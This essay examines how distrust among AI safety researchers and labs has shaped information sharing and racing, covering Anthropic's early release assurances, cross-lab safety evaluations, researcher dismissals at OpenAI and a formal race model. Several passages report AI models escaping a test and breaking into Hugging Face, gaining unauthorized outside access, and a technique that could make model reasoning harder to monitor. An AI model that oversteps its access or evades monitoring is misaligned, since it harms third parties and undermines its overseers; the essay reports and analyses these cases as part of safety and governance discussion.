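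The four tests for telling distrust from disagreement show neither in METR's separation. There was no public dispute that a guarantee could have settled, and there is no record of earlier complaints. The only change anyone is known to have wanted was independence, and Barnes used it to continue the same work. The separation was easy because the two groups weren't competing for customers and neither thought the other's work was dangerous, but it shows that safety researchers can leave an organization without a loss of trust.

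Administratively, the founding of Mechanize was similar, in that a few people left a nonprofit to do work that no longer fitted there. People were angry about what the new company planned to do.

### What Anthropic told its early supporters

Before Anthropic had a product, its founders had to persuade safety-minded donors and researchers that another lab would not make the race worse. Several people came away believing the company had promised not to push the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than any its competitors had released. After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence", people began to compare what they had heard.

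| Who | Connection to Anthropic | What they recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook | Early investor | A commitment not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a release |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI | Talked with Dario Amodei in October 2022 | A plan to build the best models for research but release only second-best ones |
| Nishad Singh, former executive of the crypto exchange FTX | FTX invested in 2022 | The same as Moskovitz, according to a critic of Anthropic |
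| Evan Hubinger | Asked about its strategy before he joined | A looser plan to think carefully about releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety |
| Several unnamed employees | Staff | A priority at the time, but never an explicit commitment |

Moskovitz's account is fairly credible because he owned part of the company and had little to gain from embarrassing it, though his post has disappeared and is now known only from other people's descriptions. Gwern had no obvious financial interest and gave a detailed account, but he was describing a conversation from about 17 months earlier. Hubinger's account is worth considering because he is fairly honest about Anthropic's failings, but he works there and can report only what he was personally told.

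Some of the other evidence proved unreliable when people checked it. A critic quoted an employee as saying in early 2023 that Anthropic wanted to be near the front but not at it. The quotation was actually another person's summary from memory, and the critic removed it and apologized. Someone else remembered an employee saying that the company meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but the employee later denied this.

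The written record is more qualified than the recollections. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, said the company generally did not publish capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company did not promise to keep letting others go first, though a reader could easily conclude from this that it would.

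A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it would build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. This seems to contradict what Moskovitz remembered, though Gwern saw no direct contradiction because a lab can build the best model without selling access to it. But investors would have expected a product eventually, so each audience probably heard the part of the plan it liked.

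The evidence from Anthropic's early releases is inconclusive. Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, as Gwern's version of the plan would predict, but a lab trying its hardest and failing to catch up would also release weaker models.

The most likely explanation is that Amodei did intend to hold back in 2022, said so more firmly to some people than to others, and changed his mind after ChatGPT started a commercial race that November. Changing the plan would not have been dishonest, but he should have told the people who had relied on it. One LessWrong moderator argued that even an innocent misunderstanding would be serious, given how much money Anthropic was raising and how dangerous its product might be. Gwern said he would probably stop giving the company ideas for a while.

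This dispute is more about trust than the others. The critics wanted Anthropic to say openly that its policy had changed, or to explain how its releases fitted the old one, and that would have satisfied some of them. The researcher who had worked in secret at MIRI thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but he believed its leaders had been either dishonest or negligent about predicting their own behavior. Since he did not object to the policy, his complaint can only be about their reliability.

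The timing of the complaints is weaker evidence. Moskovitz and Gwern described the assurances only after Claude 3 came out, but they had no reason to object while Anthropic seemed to be following them.

### The argument on the forums

In 2025 two critics used this dispute in much longer attacks on Anthropic. One argued that its founders had been speeding up AI since their time at OpenAI while giving safety as the reason. The other, in November, called the company untrustworthy and urged its staff to demand answers. He wrote that Anthropic promised in its 2023 safety policy to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, then dropped the promise from a later version without listing the change, a claim anyone can check by comparing the documents.

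The critic's claims about SB 1047 are harder to check. The 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. The critic said Anthropic had worked to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than other labs only because its staff objected. An Anthropic employee called the first claim complicated and the other two false. The employee said the company was trying to turn a strong bill that couldn't become law into a weaker one that could. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts, because the critic relied partly on anonymous sources and the employee on inside knowledge.

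Another commenter objected to calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" without comparing it with other labs or with companies in general. He wanted critics to name a standard and show where the company fell short, and to consider that leaders sometimes change their minds for good reasons. About two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to defend Anthropic. His objection to the headline is fair, but it applies much less to the complaint about the dropped promise, which is based on the company's own written standard.

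One employee, who had joined in 2021, gave a more personal defense. He said he had written down in advance what would make him quit, including a severe or willful violation of the safety policy, or abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. He strongly disagreed with the critics and said he would have left years earlier if they were right. Commenters asked whether his staying was therefore evidence that Anthropic's leaders had never lied about anything important.

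The employee's judgment is some evidence, because he knew things that outsiders did not. But he decided for himself whether Anthropic had crossed one of his lines. After the company dropped its pause pledge in 2026, a commenter asked why this didn't count as a violation, and what would count if it didn't. Anthropic had changed the policy through its official process, so the employee could truthfully say that the company had not violated it. His resignation is therefore an unreliable warning for anyone worried about the company rewriting its rules.

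### Money, marriage and effective altruism

Anthropic's first large investors included Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both major donors to AI safety. FTX later invested $500 million for non-voting shares. Moskovitz also provides most of the money for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and another staff member, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

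Critics think these ties have protected the company from scrutiny. A commenter on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, an early plea on the effective altruism forum, said that many newcomers to AI safety liked Anthropic by default because of its association with the movement. In 2025, a newcomer wrote that they had heard some groups were afraid to campaign for stricter AI policies because Open Philanthropy funded them and the policies might hurt Anthropic. This is hearsay, but a small charity that depends on one main donor can become cautious even if the donor never threatens it.

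Defenders can reply that the overlap is ordinary, because very few people worried about AI catastrophe in the mid-2010s, and they met, shared houses and married one another before Anthropic existed. That is a good answer to anyone who suspects a plot, but the conflict of interest remains, because an honest person can be biased in favor of his wife's company without noticing. Even critics who believed everything Karnofsky said would have reason to want someone else to judge grants that affected Anthropic. The usual remedies are disclosure and stepping aside from decisions. This problem is separate from both distrust, as defined here, and disputes about AI strategy.

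Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic in more detail than most. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so the company would have gone to venture capitalists if he had refused. He also gives his profits to AI safety, and thought his donations would be needed most if AI advanced quickly. He accepted that safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

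Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down the same opportunity. He thought Anthropic's work would increase the risk of catastrophe, and he didn't want to signal approval of its plans. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Tallinn and Dai feared the same outcome, and neither accused the other of dishonesty. They disagreed about whether someone with that fear should help a careful lab build AI or refuse to take part. Tallinn called the criticism of his choice fair, and said that Dai's worry about signaling approval had made him hesitate at the time, when he discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky. He invested anyway, and when he tried to imagine having refused, the result did not seem obviously better to him.

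## Effects on the sharing of information

In 2019, many of the people most worried about AI worked at OpenAI and could simply ask one another what they had found. By 2026 they were spread across competing labs and independent groups, and had to decide what to tell people they no longer worked with and sometimes no longer trusted. They hold four kinds of information that others might want:

- methods that make models more capable, such as a cheaper way to train them;
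- safety research, such as a test of whether a model deceives its users;
- incidents and dangerous findings, such as a model breaking into another company's servers; and
- facts about a lab's own plans, such as what it will build next and with which safeguards.

Distrust should affect some of these more than others. A lab that gives a rival a better training method loses its advantage even if the rival is honest, so it has a reason to keep the method secret whether or not it trusts the rival. But when a lab tells a rival about an accident, the main danger is that the rival will leak it. Suppose the lab gains 2 if the rival keeps quiet and fixes the same flaw, but loses 6 if the rival talks. By Coleman's rule, the lab should share only if it thinks the rival is more than 75 percent likely to keep quiet.

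A lab's plans require the most trust because nobody can check them until the lab carries them out. Readers can often check the results of published safety research, so it requires less trust.

### Methods that make models more capable

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data, training method and the amount of computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

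OpenAI's founders were discussing sharing less of their research before they came to distrust one another. In January 2016, when they were still on good terms, Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, while sharing safety research would become more important.

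The splits did contribute indirectly by creating more competitors to hide methods from. Anthropic launched Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

Labs also keep methods from their own staff. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic limited how many employees knew about each technique for making training more efficient, so that few people could leak all of them. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted similar rules, and that employees could discuss one project in shared offices only with colleagues who had clearance. These restrictions make theft harder, but they can also prevent safety researchers from knowing how their lab trained the models they are testing.

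### Safety research

Labs still share a good deal of safety research. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published a paper on monitoring how models reason. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another model can check it for signs that the model plans to cheat. The researchers warned that developers could lose this ability, for example by adopting designs that reason in numbers instead of words. They asked labs to measure how well each model's reasoning can be monitored and to consider the results when deciding how to train the next one.

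Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent critic of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, were both co-authors of the paper. Sutskever and John Schulman, by then at two other labs, endorsed it. So people who had left OpenAI on bad terms could still work with its leaders on safety. But the paper was easy to agree on because it revealed no valuable methods and committed nobody to anything. The two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, didn't work for a frontier lab at the time, so no lab had to follow a rival's lead.

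OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer, each running its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Both eased some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering.

| Test | What OpenAI wanted to know | How the Claude models did |
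|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model obey its developer when a user tries to override the developer's instructions? | Slightly better than o3, and better than the other OpenAI models by more |
| Jailbreaking | Can users trick the model into ignoring its safeguards? | Generally worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Does the model make up facts when it can't look them up? | Refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, and were often wrong when they did answer |
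| Scheming | Does the model deceive people or pursue hidden aims? | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall |

According to OpenAI's summary, Anthropic's tests found that o3 performed well but that OpenAI's models could improve at refusing to help with misuse and at not flattering users. Some of the tests addressed questions that OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

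OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, since each lab knew its own models better and OpenAI had written some of its tests to exploit weaknesses in its own models. It still published results in which a competitor's models beat its own, which makes the exercise more credible than most of what labs say about each other.

The exercise required little trust, however. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the same public interface that paying customers use, so apart from the eased safeguards, an outsider with an account could have run much the same tests. According to OpenAI, the models were already public, although Fortune (2026) later described the labs as testing each other's models before release, which would have required far more trust.

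*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on August 1, 2025, because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. OpenAI called such testing standard industry practice. Anthropic told Wired that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Anthropic was therefore trying to stop a competitor from using its product while still sharing information about safety, although competitive use and safety testing can involve asking a model the same questions.

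In 2026 the companies and their lawyers discussed another round of testing each other's models, this time under a legally binding contract. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, each would get access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would promise to keep none of the other's data. Its source was The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose title suggests that they had not signed. Their staff were negotiating even though Sam Altman and Amodei refused that year to hold hands for a group photo with India's prime minister.

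AI labs never share some of their safety research. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and that this had a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If Kokotajlo is right, the obstacle to sharing was the company's concern for its reputation, and better relations with Anthropic would not have removed it.

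### Incidents and dangerous findings

The main official channel for sharing dangerous findings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several labs founded in July 2023. All its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three types of information, as set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models, such as a new way to get around their safeguards;
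- threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

The six companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn only to make AI safer or more secure, for instance to improve a safeguard or design a test. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for Anthropic to warn researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks it was publishing.

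The companies have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements, but it hasn't published how many reports each company made or what changed as a result. It represents the companies whose cooperation it is judging, so outsiders can't tell whether the members share their worst problems or only those that cause little embarrassment.

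The Forum describes such sharing as "heavily trust-dependent". In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warned that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. It recommended keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reports to governments, so that a company would not have to report an incident merely because it had told a rival. It also considered voluntary channels better for near misses. This is a reasonable way to encourage candor, but it suits companies that would rather not report near misses to a regulator.

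Three companies whose founders had left OpenAI's leadership are missing from the list: xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The last two are young and small. Musk's distrust of OpenAI may help explain xAI's absence, but there is no direct evidence for this. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member labs.

Labs have also disclosed incidents to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) noted that every major AI lab had recently reported a cyber incident. OpenAI said its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems after somebody accidentally gave them an internet connection. A lab has less reason to hide an incident when its rivals are admitting to similar ones, and it may be unable to hide one in which the victim is another company.

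The most serious known finding concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

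The companies did not say whether they had shown each other what they found. They may not have needed to, since each could tell the government without trusting its rival, and the government could compare the two reports. Using an intermediary like this is probably the best way for two labs on bad terms to handle a dangerous discovery. Even if the companies trusted each other completely, they had good reason to keep the details from everyone else, because an attacker could use them. MIRI and Conjecture had also kept research secret for fear of helping strangers do harm.

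The public, however, has few details. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that the companies named no affected algorithm. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice that day the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. People can still act on the advice without the details. Anthropic and OpenAI said that newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses, and that they were moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

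### Facts about a lab's own plans

Outsiders know least about what labs are planning and how they use their models internally. A lab may run a powerful model for months before releasing it. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said labs had often not put safeguards on the models they use internally.

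AI labs decide which outsiders can test their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test its new models. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. Both companies were meanwhile expanding their work with private evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about how independent those evaluators are. In October, the two companies were discussing how much control they should have over evaluators' reports, according to *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026).

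Former employees are another source of information about labs' plans, which is partly why OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements were so damaging. Labs also want to know how close their rivals are to their next breakthrough, although in one formal model this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

Labs sometimes cannot make each other safer without discussing their plans. If a design that reasons in numbers turned out to be cheaper, a lab that rejected it for safety would lose money unless its rivals rejected it too. To agree on this, the labs would have to tell one another which designs they were considering. In 2026 Balesni, who by then worked at OpenAI, was trying to arrange such commitments between companies. OpenAI dismissed him that fall.

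### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR's staff and a Redwood Research employee work from its offices for six days to study how its models had behaved. Korbak, now also at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there. METR published a detailed report in late August. On September 12, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

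On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and "breaking the trust essential to our work". They had reportedly shared some of the information with an outside safety organization, but the reports did not identify the information or the organization.

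A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety committees, and each also posted an account online. In the letter, they denied having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing during the investigation. He posted that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
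- Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, had kept his managers informed, and had understood that senior people at OpenAI supported his work with other companies.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She had clicked on a sensitive message by mistake, she said, and told the executive within minutes.

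The three also denied telling The Information about a technique in OpenAI's Astra models that might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. They said the leak had hurt their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Colleagues were apparently repeating a rumor about a memo to the board. The three said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed the researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. The company said it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed, and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted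 the company as saying it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". A spokesperson also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but did not directly say which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

It is hard to judge who is right. OpenAI has evidence that outsiders haven't seen, and may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. The three have an interest in describing their conduct as innocent. Both accounts of Korbak could be partly true, because he could have had permission to talk to METR and still told it something he shouldn't have. But OpenAI says its policies were clear, while he says they were unfinished. The company could help settle that by publishing the rules that applied during the investigation, which would reveal nothing about any individual.

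Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. All of them had posted in September about safety or slowing AI development. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI, so speaking out alone cannot explain why the company chose these three. If Wang's account is accurate, the stated reason in her case did not involve outside groups, so there may be no single explanation.

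OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says he received an official warning for this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he said the stated reason was that he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him because of his security concerns. In both years, researchers thought they were following normal practice by showing outsiders an edited document, and the company apparently disagreed.

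The dismissals may discourage sharing even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so she will probably say less than the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside groups, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to honor Altman's promise to evaluators. OpenAI told its staff that it agreed with the recommendations and said it was about to sign contracts with outside assessors. Contracts could replace some of the personal trust that Korbak had relied on, but evaluators would still depend on employees to tell them what to look for.

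### Commerce, theft and competition law

Commercial interests best explain why AI labs withhold their methods, and labs would keep many secrets even if their researchers had never lost trust in one another. Google DeepMind grew more secretive without losing a group of founders over doubts about its chief executive's honesty. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was delaying some strategically important papers by six months. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish.

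Fear of theft explains the compartments inside labs better than commerce does, since a company has little commercial reason to hide a method from employees who could use it. OpenAI tightened its rules after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. But a shared fear of theft can also lead rivals to cooperate, even if they don't like each other. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum to share ways to detect distillation, according to a blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

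Competition law mostly affects the sharing of plans. If rivals told each other when they would release their next models, or agreed to delay them, a court might treat this as collusion. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers before the members signed even their narrow agreement. But competition law can't explain why a lab would keep its plans from a government institute or an evaluator, neither of which competes with it.

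It is therefore hard to show that distrust between labs has by itself stopped much information from being shared. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders get on worst, are the two labs that tested each other's models. Distrust may explain why they limited the tests to released models and later wanted a binding contract, but cautious lawyers would have advised much the same. Distrust has had its clearest effect so far inside OpenAI, which stopped trusting three employees whose jobs involved talking to outsiders.

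### What former colleagues tell one another

Official channels carry only what a company has approved. A former colleague can share much more, such as that an experiment failed, that a published result looks better than it is, or that a safety team is struggling to get computing power. People who have worked together also know whom to ask and how much to trust the answer.

In the 1980s the economist Eric von Hippel found that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly helped one another with technical problems. They expected favors in return and held back knowledge that gave their own firm an important advantage. If AI researchers behave similarly, they are probably more willing to share safety warnings than training methods with friends at other organizations.

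There is some evidence that personal ties between AI organizations help them share information. Amodei says he swaps safety ideas with Google all the time. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that the effort to protect monitoring could succeed only through "extensive communication with external parties". Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Balesni had helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, so they knew people at many of the organizations that had to cooperate. In 2023, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders within days of firing Altman, which would have been much harder if they had been strangers.

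People who pass on confidential information have good reason to hide it, so there is little direct evidence of what people tell each other. Nobody knows how many useful warnings people have shared this way, because the public mostly hears about exchanges that end in an accusation, such as Thinking Machines' claim that Barret Zoph had shared secrets with competitors.

Private conversations are also unreliable, as Anthropic's early supporters found when they compared what they had heard about its plans. Such conversations reach only people with the right personal connections, so a regulator, or a researcher who never worked at a frontier lab, may hear nothing. A quarrel between two people can end an exchange of information that nobody else knew about.

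## Effects on the race between labs

Distrust between labs may do less harm by keeping them from sharing what they know than by making them compete harder. The argument that splits among safety-minded researchers have made a catastrophe more likely has three premises:

1. Splits create additional labs that can build the most capable models.
2. Labs that distrust one another cut safety in order to win.
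3. This is what happened after people left OpenAI.

### Did the splits create capable rivals?

Anthropic certainly became a competitor in the race. In March 2024, three years after its founding, it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, according to Perrigo's Time profile *Inside Anthropic*. The other new labs are less convincing examples of a breakdown of trust creating a competitor. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines Lab had released a leading model by mid-2026. Elon Musk's xAI did join the race, but he had left OpenAI mostly over strategy.

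A split also weakens the lab that people leave. Several of Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3, and if they had stayed, OpenAI might have built its next models sooner. But by mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google, which were unlikely then to invest that money in OpenAI, a partner of Microsoft. So the two labs together probably had more to spend than OpenAI would have had alone.

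The split also put its leaders under time pressure. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that Dario Amodei's group felt it had to leave OpenAI soon or not at all, and one member told her that they were "on a clock". Some of them had helped discover scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. These laws implied that the cost of training a competitive model would keep rising, so a new lab that waited might never catch up.

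### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why n teams racing to build the first powerful AI might cut safety precautions. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

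The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 0.5, a team with no skill and no precautions beats the most skilled team when the skilled team insists on complete safety. If μ is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, similarly interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

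Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

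- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra victory gains it s·e. The total gain is ε·s·e/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now riskier by ε. This costs it ε/n.

A team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which means s·e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(n·e). If μ/(n·e) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

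With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2. Adding a third team lowers it to 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. But three teams with an enmity of 1/2 would choose 2/3, which is safer than two teams with an enmity of 1. Only the product of enmity and the number of teams n matters here, so adding a third team doesn't change the risk if enmity also falls by a third. A split caused by distrust is dangerous in this model because it adds a team and probably also raises enmity.

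The teams would all prefer a safer race. If two teams with e = 1 both chose complete safety, each would have a payoff of 0.5, because it would win half the time. At the equilibrium, each gets only 0.25. But if both started with complete safety, either could cut its safety level to 0.9, raise its chance of winning to almost 60 percent and increase its payoff to about 0.54. The other would then have a reason to cut its safety level too.

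### Why knowing more about rivals can be worse

One might expect teams to calm down once they knew how far ahead or behind they were. In this model they usually take more risks. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
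| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1/2 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

When everyone knows everything, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose there are two teams, e = 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by cutting its own to just under 0.3, and it will, because it thinks losing is worth nothing. The leader is secure only at 0.2, where its rival would have to abandon all precautions to catch up. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. The average lead between two teams is a third of μ, so with μ = 1 the leader's safety level averages 1/3, compared with 1/2 when both teams are ignorant.

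When teams know only their own capability, a weak team takes few precautions because it can win only by taking risks, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. This produces one exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk. When μ is large enough, adding teams lowers the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took few precautions.

Real labs are probably closest to the right-hand column, since they publish test scores and hire one another's staff. Former colleagues also know more than most rivals about each other's methods and plans. In this model, that knowledge makes a race between them more dangerous, unless they also dislike each other less than most rivals do.

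### Enmity, distrust and what the model leaves out

Enmity is different from distrust, since a lab can believe everything its rival says and still dread the rival winning. Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis would control AGI was mainly enmity. But distrust can increase enmity, because a researcher who thinks a rival's chief executive is dishonest will worry about what that executive would do with a powerful AI, even a safe one.

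Distrust can also add to the pressure in a way the model omits. In the model's no-information equilibrium, all teams are equally careful, and each can work out that its rivals are as careful as it is. Suppose instead that a lab with a safety level of 0.8 and an enmity of only 0.2 thinks its rival's safety level is 0.5. It values winning at 0.8 and losing at 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, a difference of 0.4. If it thought the rival was as careful as itself, it would value losing at 0.64, and the difference would be only 0.16. Disbelieving the rival's safety promises therefore makes winning two and a half times as important to the lab, with no increase in enmity.

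The model makes several other simplifications that matter for AI labs. It has one race with one winner, whereas real labs release new AI systems every few months and can learn from failures short of disaster. The teams cannot make agreements, and no government or customer punishes a careless one. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but Amodei trusts Hassabis far more than he trusts Sam Altman. The model also adds a new team without taking anyone from the existing ones, but when a real lab splits, the new lab takes people from the old one.

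The numbers in the table are therefore not estimates. The model is useful mainly for showing that a careful team can cut back on safety without being reckless or mistaken. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could lower the risk by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging, and OpenAI promised to do roughly that in its merge-and-assist clause.

### How people behave in a small race

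Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. In each round, paired volunteers chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice increased the risk that the player would suffer a setback if she won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

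The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices, but their opponent's last move did. In the most detailed analysis, which covered 338 players, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round by about 80 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

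These patterns fit the second premise, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated. The players also risked harm only to themselves. People might be more careful if a mistake would hurt everyone, or less careful if they expected somebody else to make it anyway. Because the players had no history with their opponents, the experiment suggests that competition can lead to risk-taking without any distrust.

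### When restraint is rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that such a race need not end badly. They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. Labs cooperate by continuing to invest enough in safety, and they can still compete on everything else.

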